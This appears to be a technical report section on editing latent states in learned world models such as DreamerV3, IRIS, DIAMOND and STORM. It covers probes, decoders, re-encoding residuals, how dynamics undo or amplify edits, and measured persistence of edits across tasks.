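Re-encoding the decoded frame can reveal a problem that the frame itself doesn't show. Suppose a latent state stores the ball's position twice, so that natural states always have the form $(a, a)$, and an edit changes $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$. If the decoder uses only the first number, it draws a flawless frame with the ball at 3. Encoding that frame gives $(3, 3)$. The residual, which is the distance between this state and the edited one, is 2, showing that the picture doesn't match the edited state.

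The residual needs a baseline because even natural states rarely come back unchanged after decoding and re-encoding. For example, a single frame doesn't show speed, so any speed stored in the latent may be lost. In DreamerV3, the encoder also needs the memory $h_t$, so the researcher has to re-encode the image with the same memory used to decode it. This tests whether $z_t$ fits that memory and image, but it can't test the memory itself, because the decoder and encoder both use it as an input.

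### Familiar pictures of unfamiliar states

A decoder learns to draw the scenes in its training data, and it may draw one of them even when the latent state represents something else. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call a version of this "perceptual hallucination". They trained a 350-million-parameter model of the Dreamer 4 type on 200 simulated tasks. When they showed it a new maze, the reconstruction could place the agent and the goal correctly but show the walls of a maze from training. The error occurs before the model predicts anything, and the dynamics then continue from the wrong maze.

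Hansen and Wang measured the problem on ten training tasks and ten new ones. They report reconstruction quality in decibels, where a gap of 20 decibels is a hundredfold difference in squared error. They divided the residual by the typical change in the latent state between steps, because fast scenes otherwise have larger residuals.

| Model | Tasks | Reconstruction quality (higher is better) | Normalized residual (lower is better) |
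|---|---|---|---|
| Original | From training | 37.7 | 1.33 |
| Original | New | 17.4 | 3.86 |
| Encoder, decoder and dynamics trained further on both sets | From training | 39.2 | 1.02 |
| Encoder, decoder and dynamics trained further on both sets | New | 37.9 | 0.98 |

Training only the dynamics on the new tasks left reconstruction quality at 17.2, which confirms that the fault lay in the encoder and decoder. The fault is avoidable, since Wan 2.1, an image encoder and decoder trained on far more varied data, scored about 36.5 on both sets of tasks.

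A decoder can hide a contradiction in an edited state. Suppose a weak edit leaves a Breakout state with traces of one ball on the left and another on the right. A decoder trained only on frames with one ball may draw only the stronger trace and produce a clean frame. The researcher would then see either a complete success or no effect at all, even though the state contains both traces.

A large residual can expose this, but a small one doesn't rule it out. In the maze example, the encoder may have already converted the unseen maze into the code for a familiar one. The decoder then draws the familiar maze, the encoder returns the same code, and the residual is zero. Only a comparison with the original image reveals the error. Someone with access to the simulator can make a similar comparison for an edit. They render the intended scene, encode it to get the native counterfactual state, and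 decode both that state and the edited one. Both pictures come from the same decoder, so its usual faults should appear in both, and the remaining differences are more likely to come from the edit.

Some evidence suggests that the residual tracks real failures. Hansen and Wang used it to identify tasks where the agent's actions had little effect on the model's predictions, with an AUROC of 0.887, and tasks where the model's rollouts were no better than repeating the last frame, with an AUROC of 0.919. However, the amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.803 and 0.927, so part of the normalized residual's success may come from the motion it is divided by. These tests also used the model's ordinary predictions, and edited states may fail differently.

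### Readings that the dynamics ignore

An accurate probe shows that a quantity can be estimated from the state, but the dynamics may not use the numbers the probe relies on. In the example with two copies of the ball's position, a probe that reads only the first number is perfect on every natural state. If the dynamics use only the second, changing $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$ moves the probe's reading by 2 but doesn't change the ball's predicted path. The decoded frame would look right too, because the decoder also uses the first number.

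*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, a probe with access to all the activations at the relevant layers was at least 99.9% accurate, but edits along one or several directions had no spatially selective effect. The paper suggests looking first for layers where a probe restricted to a single direction works. That may save time, but it doesn't guarantee that edits will work, since such a probe was also informative in BAGEL.

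*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can explain nearly all the variance in a quantity while its direction accounts for only a small share of the variance in the state. An edit that is small relative to the whole state could therefore move it far outside its natural range along that direction.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without regularization favour directions that fail under intervention. It tests a direction by swapping the activation's component along it between prompts, instead of pushing the activation along it. In the language model Llama-2-7B, it replaces the component from a prompt about someone born in the 1920s with the value from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s, then measures how far the model's expected decade moves. The edit has a natural size because the new value comes from a real prompt,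 and the effect is measured from the model's output instead of the probe. The equivalent in Breakout would be to swap the component between a game with the ball on the left and one with it on the right, then measure where the model predicts the ball a few frames later.

Yao and colleagues tested an "inverse probe", an editor that calculates how much a readout should change, then finds the smallest edit to the activations that would produce that change. Its best immediate result was a gain of 2.17 percentage points, for STORM on the survival game Crafter. Patching in the activation computed from the real observation gained 8.32 points there. On a pole-balancing task, the inverse probe made STORM's prediction 0.28 points worse, while the patch improved it by 12.05. The comparison isn't entirely fair because Yao and colleagues limited the size of the inverse probe's edits but not of the patch.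 Still, the patch's gains show that a useful correction existed at the place they were editing, and the inverse probe mostly failed to find it.

### What Zhang's edits measured

The Breakout edits described at the start of this report show how much the conclusion depends on what the researcher reads afterwards. Zhang trained probes on two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, using 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, with the true positions from the game's memory as labels. Control probes, trained with shuffled labels or on a model with random weights, did worse than always guessing the average, as they should. Probes on raw pixels also failed to find the ball, but they recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, so reading those two from a latent state is unremarkable.

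(Zhang also reports a "selectivity gap", which is unrelated to selectivity as defined above. It is the extra variance that a nonlinear probe explains compared with a linear one.)

Zhang reports edit results only for IRIS on Breakout, at layer 5 of its ten-layer transformer. For each push of size $\alpha$, Zhang measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited predictions for the next tokens, the codes from which IRIS builds a frame. The correlation between $\alpha$ and this divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, the ball's height and the paddle.

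The correlation sounds like strong evidence, but almost any direction would produce it. The divergence is zero when $\alpha = 0$ and can't be negative, so for small pushes it grows roughly with $\alpha^2$ along any direction that affects the output at all. If the sizes of the pushes are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{15}}{4} \approx 0.97$$

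This would also explain why the ball's height did as well as its horizontal position, even though the probe explained only 58% of the variance in height, compared with 85% for horizontal position.

The size of the effect is more informative. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. If these figures are in nats, a divergence of 0.002 means that the probability of any outcome changed by at most about 3 percentage points on average. Removing the most important of the frame's 16 tokens had an effect of more than 1.0. The average could hide a larger change in the few tokens that show the ball. Zhang reports no edits in random directions, so we also can't tell whether 0.002 is more than a random edit of the same size would cause.

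Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. That seems plausible for the paddle, but the evidence for the ball is thin. Because IRIS has an image decoder, a more direct test would be to decode the predicted frame and check whether the ball moved in the intended direction, by about the intended distance, while the paddle stayed still.

### When a bad picture is misleading

The decoder and the dynamics are separate networks, and one may work on a state where the other fails. A blurred or incomplete picture therefore doesn't necessarily mean the edit has broken the state.

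Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its game. In Breakout, the decoded frames lacked the ball even when the latent state came directly from a real observation. The agent still averaged 359 points, not far below the 383 it scored without a decoder. Guei and colleagues also varied how much weight training gave to the quality of the decoded frames. In one set of runs, a weight of 1 gave mostly incorrect frames and a score of 384, while a weight of 25 gave much better frames and a score of 359. Across all their settings, neither the weight nor the quality of the frames was clearly related to how well the agent played.

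A tiny ball contributes little to the total pixel error, so a decoder can leave it out with almost no increase in error, but an agent that ignores the ball loses the game. A ball missing from a decoded frame is therefore only weak evidence that it is missing from the latent state. This also applies to the DreamerV3 model in which Yao and colleagues' detector never found a ball.

Guei and colleagues found something similar in Gomoku, a board game in which the first player to place five stones in a row wins. MuZero's search sometimes reached impossible positions, such as those created by playing on after the game had ended. These states decoded into blurry boards, but the model's estimates of who had won stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. The part of the network that estimates the result evidently still worked on states that the decoder couldn't reconstruct clearly. This doesn't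 show whether the model could have predicted anything else correctly from those states, since a finished game has no correct next position.

In other cases, a blurry decoded image does indicate a problem with the latent. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) added a second planner to LeWorldModel that chooses intermediate latent states for the agent to aim for. On the block-pushing task Push-T, the planner often chose states that were unlike those in the training data and decoded into blurry images. The agent succeeded in 38.7% of trials with the planner's targets, compared with 73.3% when its targets were latents of real future frames. Keeping the search close to action sequences from the training data produced sharper images and raised the success rate to 48.7%.

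The planner's score didn't reveal the problem in this case. Its final predicted latent had an error of 0.011, much lower than the 0.216 from following the recorded actions. A decoded picture can therefore reveal a problem that a numerical objective misses, but the researcher has to run the model forward to see whether the dynamics are affected.

### Decoders trained afterwards

A joint-embedding model has no decoder, so researchers who want pictures from one usually freeze the trained model, encode many real frames, and train a decoder to reconstruct each frame from its latent. *H-JEPA* (2026) does this for a model with several levels of latent states, and states that the decoder is for visualization only. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a 12-block transformer for 100 epochs to draw robot scenes from the features of V-JEPA 2, a large video model. *Latent Goal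 Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trained a lightweight decoder for LeWorldModel and found that its pictures of the same held-out frame became steadily more accurate during training. Some blur may therefore mean only that the decoder needs more training.

All of these decoders learned from latents of real frames, so their training didn't constrain what they draw for an edited latent that no real frame produces. They may therefore be wrong on exactly the states the researcher wants to inspect. Probes trained afterwards have the same problem. The world model never uses the decoder, so decoder mistakes don't affect its predictions. One precaution that takes little extra work is to train two different kinds of readout and treat any disagreement between them on an edited state as a warning.

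orikabeli took roughly this approach in the weekend experiment on LeWorldModel mentioned earlier. It is a small, informal piece of work, but it's one of the few to check what else an edit to a world model changes. The task was again Push-T. Five small networks estimated the arm's position, the block's position and the block's angle from the latent state, and each explained at least 98.4% of the variance on held-out data. A separate image decoder served as a visual check. The test set was ten fixed frames with the arm and the block near the centre, where most of the training data lies.

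Adding a direction from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels while the scene stayed coherent. Directions from the difference between two averages reached a selectivity of only about 2. Patching activations from a donor frame seemed to fail until orikabeli noticed that the patch was also changing the block's angle, because the donors' blocks were at different angles. After orikabeli matched the donors on block angle, the edit that moved the arm left reached a selectivity of 5.49. Clamping the features of a sparse autoencoder didn't work for the arm or the block. Of the five features most useful for predicting the block's vertical position, only two tracked it more closely than they tracked anything else.

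Whichever method was used, every edit that shifted the block horizontally also shifted the arm by nearly as much. orikabeli attributes this to the training data, where the block never moves without the arm, so the encoder never had to learn to separate them. This is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. The readouts were trained on the same data as the encoder, so the arm readout may partly rely on the block's position. If so, it would show the arm moving even after an edit that moved only the block.

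To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could use the simulator to render frames in which only the block has moved, then encode them. If the arm's readout changes even though the arm hasn't moved, either the readout or the encoder is mixing the two objects. If it doesn't change, the encoder can separate them, and the difference between the latents before and after the move is a natural candidate for the edit. As a stronger test, orikabeli proposes training the encoder further on frames with the arm and block placed independently, then checking whether the block becomes editable.

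The experiment also found that information can be readable at much earlier layers than those where it can be edited selectively. A linear probe explained 73% of the variance in the block's horizontal position at the first of the encoder's 12 layers, compared with about 20% in an untrained network. Yet edits were only about as selective as random ones until the ninth layer, and their selectivity jumped only at the tenth. All the edits were to the encoder, and orikabeli didn't examine what the predictor did with them. The figure of 5.49 therefore describes what the edited state appears to encode, not the future the model would predict from it.

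### Which part of DreamerV3 to read

In DreamerV3, researchers must also choose which part of the state to read. The encoder gives every option of every code a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into posterior probabilities. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested whether a task variable could be read from six representations of the same moment, using 2,048 starting states for each of four trained checkpoints.

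| What the readout received | Checkpoints that passed (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| Posterior logits | 4 |
| Posterior probabilities | 2 |
| Sampled codes, $z_t$ | 0 |
| Most likely codes (the mode) | 0 |
| Deterministic memory, $h_t$ | 0 |
| $h_t$ and $z_t$ together | 0 |

Drawing more samples didn't solve the problem. In a follow-up on four other training runs, the logits passed every time, but no number of samples up to 1,024 was enough for all four.

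A readout can fail even when the variable is present. The logits and the probabilities contain the same information, since each determines the other up to a constant, but the readout failed on the probabilities at two checkpoints. That difference must come from how easily the readout could use each format. The same may be true of $h_t$. If a readout shows no change after an edit, it may have been unable to decode the variable from that representation even before the edit, so its accuracy on natural states has to be established first.

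An edit can also look successful in the logits but almost never reach the rest of the model, because the actor and the dynamics receive the sample and the memory, not the logits. For example, raising one option's probability from 0.1% to 0.5% adds about 1.6 to its log-probability, which might be enough to move a readout, but it changes the sampled code in only about one step in 250. Vakalis didn't test whether DreamerV3's dynamics carry the variable forward.

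During a rollout, the model receives no new image, so there is no posterior to read. Re-encoding the decoded frame produces one, so the final step of the check gives the researcher both a residual and the posterior, which Vakalis found to be the most readable representation. But the reading then depends on the decoder, and any mistake in the decoded frame will affect it.

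## How the learned dynamics can undo, spread or amplify an edit

A decoded picture shows the edited state at one moment. In a rollout, the model computes every later state from the edited state, so the edit may fade, grow or turn into a change to something else. Snap-back, in which the learned dynamics pull the state towards familiar ones, is only one of these outcomes.

### Following a small edit

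Let $s_k$ be the model's complete state after $k$ steps of an unedited rollout, and let $F$ be one step of the dynamics. For Dreamer, $s_k$ includes both the memory and the codes, and for STORM it includes the cached history. A second rollout starts from the edited state $s_0 + \delta_0$ and uses the same actions and random draws, so the edit is the only difference. If $\delta_k$ is the gap between the two rollouts after $k$ steps, then

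$$\delta_{k+1} = F(s_k + \delta_k) - F(s_k) \approx J_k\,\delta_k$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $s_k$, a matrix of local sensitivities. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in output number $i$ per unit of change in input number $j$. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

$$\delta_k \approx J_{k-1} \cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$$

A state with only two numbers is enough to show what such a product can do. Suppose every step has the Jacobian

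$$J = r\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

which multiplies the length of the edit by $r$ and turns it by the angle $\theta$. The edit fades if $r$ is below 1 and grows if $r$ is above 1. With $r = 0.9$ and $\theta = 30°$, an edit to the first number has 73% of its original size after three steps, and all of it is now in the second number.

In *Koopman Dreamer*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the memory update of a Dreamer-type model around blocks like this one, with limits on $r$. They point out that in ordinary world models, contraction and persistence come from the data and training rather than the design. Strong contraction keeps errors small but can erase information the model needs, and their most contractive setting wasn't always the best.

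Real Jacobians change from step to step, and one matrix can stretch some directions while it shrinks others. An edit can also grow for a while when every eigenvalue (the factor by which a matrix scales a direction it doesn't turn) is below 1. Suppose a latent has two numbers, and each step multiplies both by 0.9 and also adds twice the second number's previous value to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but an edit of size 1 to the second number changes the first by 7.7 after ten steps before the effect starts to fade. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) summarizes learned simulators by the size of the largest eigenvalue of their one-step Jacobian, which would classify this example as contracting.

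Yao and colleagues show that each step of the approximation adds an error of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}M\lVert\delta_k\rVert^2$, where $M$ bounds the curvature of the dynamics, and that later Jacobians carry these errors forward. Halving an edit therefore quarters the error bound for the next step. For a large edit, the Jacobians of the unedited rollout may predict the wrong outcome.

### Why training doesn't settle the matter

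Training penalizes $F$ only for its mistakes on natural states. If a function $g$ is zero on all of those states, the dynamics $F + g$ make the same predictions on the training data as $F$ and have the same loss. Because $g$ is zero everywhere on the sheet of natural states, the data determine how the dynamics respond to movement along it. Off the sheet, $g$ can be anything, so the loss is the same whether the dynamics shrink an off-sheet edit to a third of its size or triple it.

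*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model's average error on the data can be zero while its error elsewhere is arbitrarily large. The paper also reports experiments on a navigation task and on Push-T, using latent models similar in design to LeWorldModel. During training, the models' one-step error fell to about 0.01, but their sensitivity to a push away from natural states rose to about 10 or 11 and did not come down again. That sensitivity is a proxy computed from Jacobians, so it doesn't show how a full-sized edit would behave, but it gives no sign that better prediction makes a model return edited latents to natural states.

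Some training methods encourage a network to damp small changes. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) found that models trained with Gaussian noise on their inputs were less sensitive to small input changes in every task. DreamerV3 may have a similar tendency because its 1% uniform mixture produces stray codes. When one code contradicts the memory, it may be a stray, so the best prediction gives it less weight. The dynamics would then also discount a researcher's edit to a single code.

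### Back to the natural line

The two-coordinate example from the discussion of distance shows how snap-back can hide a failed edit. Natural states lie near the line where the two coordinates are equal, and the edit moved only the first one, from −1 to 1.5. Now suppose that each step of the dynamics keeps the average of the two coordinates and multiplies their difference by 0.3, which pulls the state back toward the line without moving it along the line.

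| Moment | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Squared distance $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Just after the edit | 1.5 | −1 | 62.6 |
| One step later | 0.63 | −0.13 | 5.7 |
| Two steps later | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The 95% threshold was 5.99, so the state passes a density check after a single step, and it eventually scores as more typical than the original state. But the first coordinate has moved by 1.25 instead of the requested 2.5, and the second has also moved by 1.25 when it should not have moved. If the coordinates are the arm and the block in Push-T, an edit meant to move only the arm has moved the block just as far.

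The state does not have to settle halfway, either. If the dynamics rely on the second coordinate and correct the first to match it, the state returns to (−1, −1), which undoes the edit. If they rely on the first, the state moves to (1.5, 1.5), and the block has followed the arm. All of these endpoints lie on the natural line and pass the check, so they can only be distinguished by comparing their coordinates with the requested change.

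With a multiplier of 1, the edit never fades and the distance stays at 62.6. With 1.2, the distance reaches 387 after five steps. With −1, the state jumps to (−1, 1.5), so the first coordinate returns to its original value and the whole edit moves to the second.

### How edits disappear in real architectures

New observations are the most obvious cause of an edit being undone. In Dreamer, each new image brings new codes, so an edit to the old ones survives only in the memory. An edit to the memory is harder to remove. Li and colleagues explain that, in models of this type, the posterior corrects only the sampled part of the state. The correction still reaches the memory indirectly, through the next update. If each new frame removed half of the remaining edit, about 6% would be left after four frames. In STORM, a new observation replaces edited codes completely, and only the cache can preserve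 a trace of them.

Sampling can erase an edit even without observations. A small shift in one code's probabilities rarely changes the sample that the dynamics receive, but a change in at least one of many codes is much more likely. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of every code's usual option from 90% to 88%, and the edited and unedited rollouts use the same random draws. Any one code then differs in only 2% of steps, but with 32 codes drawn independently, at least one differs in about 48% of steps. Because a code that differs switches completely to another option, sampling erases most small changes and enlarges the rest. The Jacobian derivation assumes smooth dynamics, so it doesn't cover these jumps.

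When only the codes are edited, the unedited memory can also undo much of the edit. Suppose the new memory of a ball's position is 80% old memory and 20% current code. If the old memory puts the ball at 10 and the edit changes the code to 2, the new memory is 8.4. The model draws its next code from that memory, so after one step the ball is back near 8.4 and about 80% of the edit is gone. An unedited history was a similar obstacle for the Rayworld edit described earlier, which had largely reversed one frame later. The memory can also help an edit last. When Yao and colleagues edited DreamerV3's codes, the effects that lasted did so mainly through the memory.

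DIAMOND's buffer is a sliding window of four frames. The model uses an edited frame for one prediction if it is the oldest in the window and for four if it is the newest. Once that frame leaves the window, the edit survives only in the frames that the model generated in the meantime. A missing brick can last indefinitely if the model copies the gap from each frame to the next, but a detail that the model doesn't redraw is lost when the edited frame leaves.

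### Telling snap-back from physics

Sometimes an edit should disappear. If a researcher nudges a ball at the bottom of a bowl, friction brings it back to rest, and a good world model should predict this. *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tests world models in simple environments, reports that prediction errors fell during long rollouts of a spinning object, probably because the object eventually stopped. Even in an accurate model, two rollouts with different initial spins would end in nearly the same state.

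*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) trained DreamerV3 on videos of a pendulum. Models trained on an undamped pendulum learned a quantity resembling energy and roughly preserved it while receiving observations, but no such invariant appeared in models trained on a damped one. An edit that gives the pendulum more energy should therefore last in the undamped models and fade in the damped ones. However, the undamped models let this quantity drift during rollouts without observations, and correcting the drift improved their predictions. Some loss of an energy edit in those models would therefore be an artefact of the drift.

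An edit's effect can also grow legitimately. A slightly different angle at one bounce can make the ball miss the paddle many frames later, and in a chaotic system almost any change grows.

The way to separate the two is to make the same change in the real simulator. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026), which studies networks that imitate solvers for physical equations, does something similar for prediction errors. It takes the mistakes that a network makes at each step, calculates how large they would have become under the true solver's Jacobian, and divides the network's actual error by the result. A ratio near 1 means that the physics accounts for the growth, while a ratio far above 1 means that the network inflates its own mistakes. The equivalent for an edit would be

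$$\rho_k = \frac{\lVert \delta_k^{\text{model}} \rVert}{\lVert \delta_k^{\text{simulator}} \rVert}$$

where each $\delta_k$ is the difference between an edited and an unedited run, in the same units, such as the positions of objects. A ratio well below 1 indicates snap-back beyond what the physics requires. The ratio compares only sizes, though, so it would be a perfect 1 if the model moved the paddle when it should have moved the ball. It also becomes unreliable once the true difference is close to zero, as with the ball in the bowl.

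### Stable regions and self-repair in language models

Language models provide some evidence that trained networks resist small changes to their internal states. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolated between two prompts' activations after the first layer and measured how the model's output changed. The output barely changed within certain regions of activation space but changed sharply at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Dissimilar prompts fell in different regions.

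If a world model's dynamics had regions like these, the size of an edit would matter in an all-or-nothing way. Suppose a single number $x$ is −1 when the ball is on the left and +1 when it's on the right, and each step of the dynamics computes

$$x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k - 0.5x_k^3$$

Both −1 and +1 are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. After an edit from −1 to −0.2, the state returns to −1 and the edit fades completely. After an edit from −1 to +0.2, the state reaches about +1 within six steps, so the edit grows from 1.2 to about 2. The Jacobian at −1 is zero, so a first-order approximation wrongly predicts that both edits will vanish immediately.

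Later work found that the resistance depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations towards various directions and measured the effect near the end of the network. Six language models resisted small rotations, but they were more sensitive to directions with a recognizable meaning, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two such directions. Random directions showed no such difference. The difference was modest, though. By their fitted formula, activations have to rotate only about 5% farther towards an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions than towards either one alone to have the same effect. Still, if world models behave the same way, a meaningful edit might not fade even when a random edit of the same size does.

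Edits built from learned features don't always meet more resistance than other edits. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Gurnee that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction disturbed a model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. It also cites later work by Lee and Heimersheim, in which these reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormally harmful compared with more realistic baselines.

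Language models can also compensate for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed the output of one attention layer and found that another layer made up for some of the loss, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the effect to layer normalization, which divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. If removing a component lowers this divisor from 10 to 8, everything that remains becomes 25% larger. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies recovery from corrupted input text. To test whether recovery depends on particular attention heads, it forces some or all of the heads in a layer to spread their attention evenly.

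These results make snap-back plausible in world models but don't show how strong it is. A stable output doesn't mean the activation has returned to its old value, since the difference may have little effect on later layers. Self-repair is also a response to something missing, whereas an edit that moves a ball supplies a new value. Finally, each layer of a language model acts once per token, but a world model applies the same dynamics at every step, so even weak damping accumulates. If each step keeps 90% of an edit, only 12% is left after 20 steps.

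### Measurements in trained world models

Few studies directly measure contraction or attractors in trained world models, and most of those follow unedited states. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) has the clearest measurements. It started rollouts from different frames and computed the ratio of how far apart the predicted states were to how far apart the encodings of the true frames were at the same step. A ratio below 1 means the rollouts converged more than the real systems did. The paper tested two ordinary predictors, a small feed-forward network and the type of transformer that LeWorldModel uses, on pendulums and other simple mechanical systems. Both predictors contracted in all five environments. After 30 to 70 steps, the transformer's ratio ranged from 0.92 for a motor-driven pendulum to 0.63 for a cart with a pole.

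Yalovetzky and colleagues explain why training allows this. They trained the predictors on eight-step rollouts. A difference that shrinks by 1% per step keeps 92% of its size over eight steps, so the shrinkage barely affects the loss. After 50 steps, about 60% is left.

All of these rollouts started from natural states, so the contraction also shrank differences between natural states. This means that even an edit that produces a perfectly natural state may fade. The two-coordinate example optimistically assumed that movement along the natural line lasts forever. Contraction isn't universal. LeWorldModel with its own encoder kept its rollouts apart, though they still drifted from the true state. Yalovetzky and colleagues also built a predictor that can't merge different states, because each step preserves volume in the latent space. It can still shrink an edit in one direction while stretching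 it in another, and in one environment its rollouts ended up 50% too far apart.

Evidence of attractors is more anecdotal. *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (2025) describes a world model that got stuck in loops of almost identical images while generating 10,000 consecutive frames of a maze. If two rollouts fell into the same loop, any difference between them would disappear, but the experiment didn't include edits.

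The best test of the Jacobian picture on an actual edit is in *Compact but Moving* (2026) by Chen and Liu, who also changed a disc's velocity with only four directions. They computed the Jacobians along the unedited rollout and used them to predict where the edit would go. The edit left its original four directions almost at once, but the directions the Jacobians predicted contained 88% to 98% of the squared change after 12 steps. When Chen and Liu restarted the model from the predicted states, it kept a median of 74% to 103% of the original edit's benefit, depending on the group of tests, across nine trained models. In this small model, much of the edit survived in a different form.

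The first-order approximation was less accurate when Chen and Liu used it to predict the edit's whole effect on the next eight steps. The median error was between 19% and 116% of the effect, and it was larger when the edit changed whether the discs would touch. This is expected, because the Jacobians of a rollout without a collision contain no information about the collision.

An edit can also persist and produce the wrong future. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, trained 35 versions of TD-MPC2, an agent with a latent world model and no decoder, to swing up a pendulum. They then edited latent states outside the range of the training data and compared the model's response, $\Delta\hat{y}$, with the simulator's response to the same change, $\Delta y$:

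$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \Delta\hat{y} - \Delta y \rVert}{\lVert \Delta y \rVert}$$

(The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator.) If the dynamics erased the edit, $\Delta\hat{y}$ would be zero and the relative error would be 1. With the standard settings, the error averaged 1.00 after 5 steps, 1.61 after 10 and 2.09 after 25. An error of 1.61 requires the model's response to be at least 0.61 times as large as the true one, so the edit still had a substantial but mostly wrong effect after ten steps.

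The 25-step figure is weaker evidence about edits, because by then the unedited predictions were no better than assuming the pendulum hadn't moved. At 10 steps, the unedited predictions were still clearly better than copying from the most similar recorded states. Francisco and colleagues read the predictions through a linear map, so some of the error may come from the readout, but snap-back alone can't explain the result.

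## How long edits last in trained world models

Most measurements in the last section came from small models of simple mechanical systems, and many tracked unedited states. Yao and colleagues ran a broader test on DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, three world models that predict images. They edited each model once, let it continue from its own predictions, and measured how much of the edit's benefit remained.

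### One repair, then eight steps alone

The three tasks were Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Each predicted frame gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well it matches the real frame. In Crafter, the score is the share of tiles that are correct, weighted by tile type. In Cartpole, it is the overlap between the predicted and the real cart and pole. In CoinRun, it measures how much of the solid ground and empty space is in the right place. Because each task is scored differently, scores are comparable only within a task.

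The test set contained 229 events from 133 episodes and levels. With three random seeds and three models, that gives 2,061 runs for each editing method.

Each run starts with real frames: four for DIAMOND, 64 for DreamerV3 and eight for STORM. The model then predicts four frames without any more real ones, which gives errors time to build up. The researchers edit the model once, while it produces the next prediction (step 0), then let it run unedited for eight more steps. The edit changes activations inside DIAMOND's denoising network, or the scores from which DreamerV3 and STORM draw their codes. It doesn't change the memory or cached history.

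An unedited run continues from the same point with the same actions and random draws, so any difference between it and the edited run comes from the edit, as in the Jacobian derivation. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) argues for this design, although it changes the agent's actions instead of the latent state. Because the model generated the original run, researchers know its random draws exactly and can reuse them. The paper leaves the experiments for later work.

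Let $q(h)$ be a frame's score at step $h$. Yao and colleagues define two gains:

$$\text{immediate gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[q_{\text{edited}}(0) - q_{\text{unedited}}(0)\big]$$

$$\text{sustained gain} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\big(q_{\text{edited}}(h) - q_{\text{unedited}}(h)\big)\Big]$$

The averages give every episode or level equal weight. The full formula also skips frames that can't be scored, but that removed only two of the 1,832 later frames.

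To measure the most an edit could achieve, the researchers used reference patching, which replaces an activation with the one the model computes from real observations. For DreamerV3 and STORM, the new value comes from the posterior, which uses the real frame at the moment of the edit. For DIAMOND, it is the activation the network computes when the four preceding frames are real instead of generated. Reference patching serves only as a benchmark, because someone editing a rollout wouldn't normally have this information.

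All of these edits are meant to return the model's prediction to what really happened, whereas a counterfactual edit, such as moving the Breakout ball to the left, changes it to something that didn't happen. After only four predictions, the model's memory should still mostly match the real frame. An edit that contradicts the memory would probably be harder to maintain, so these results may be optimistic for counterfactual edits.

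### Some gains fade and others grow

The table gives the results of reference patching in percentage points, along with the sustained gain of the best of ten practical editors.

| Model | Task | Immediate gain | Sustained gain | Gain at step 8 | Best practical editor, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 | 0.32 |
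| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 | 0.44 |

Reference patching improved later predictions in all nine combinations, and every 95% confidence interval for its sustained gain was above zero. It also beat the best practical editor in eight of the nine, although its lead for STORM on Crafter could be due to chance.

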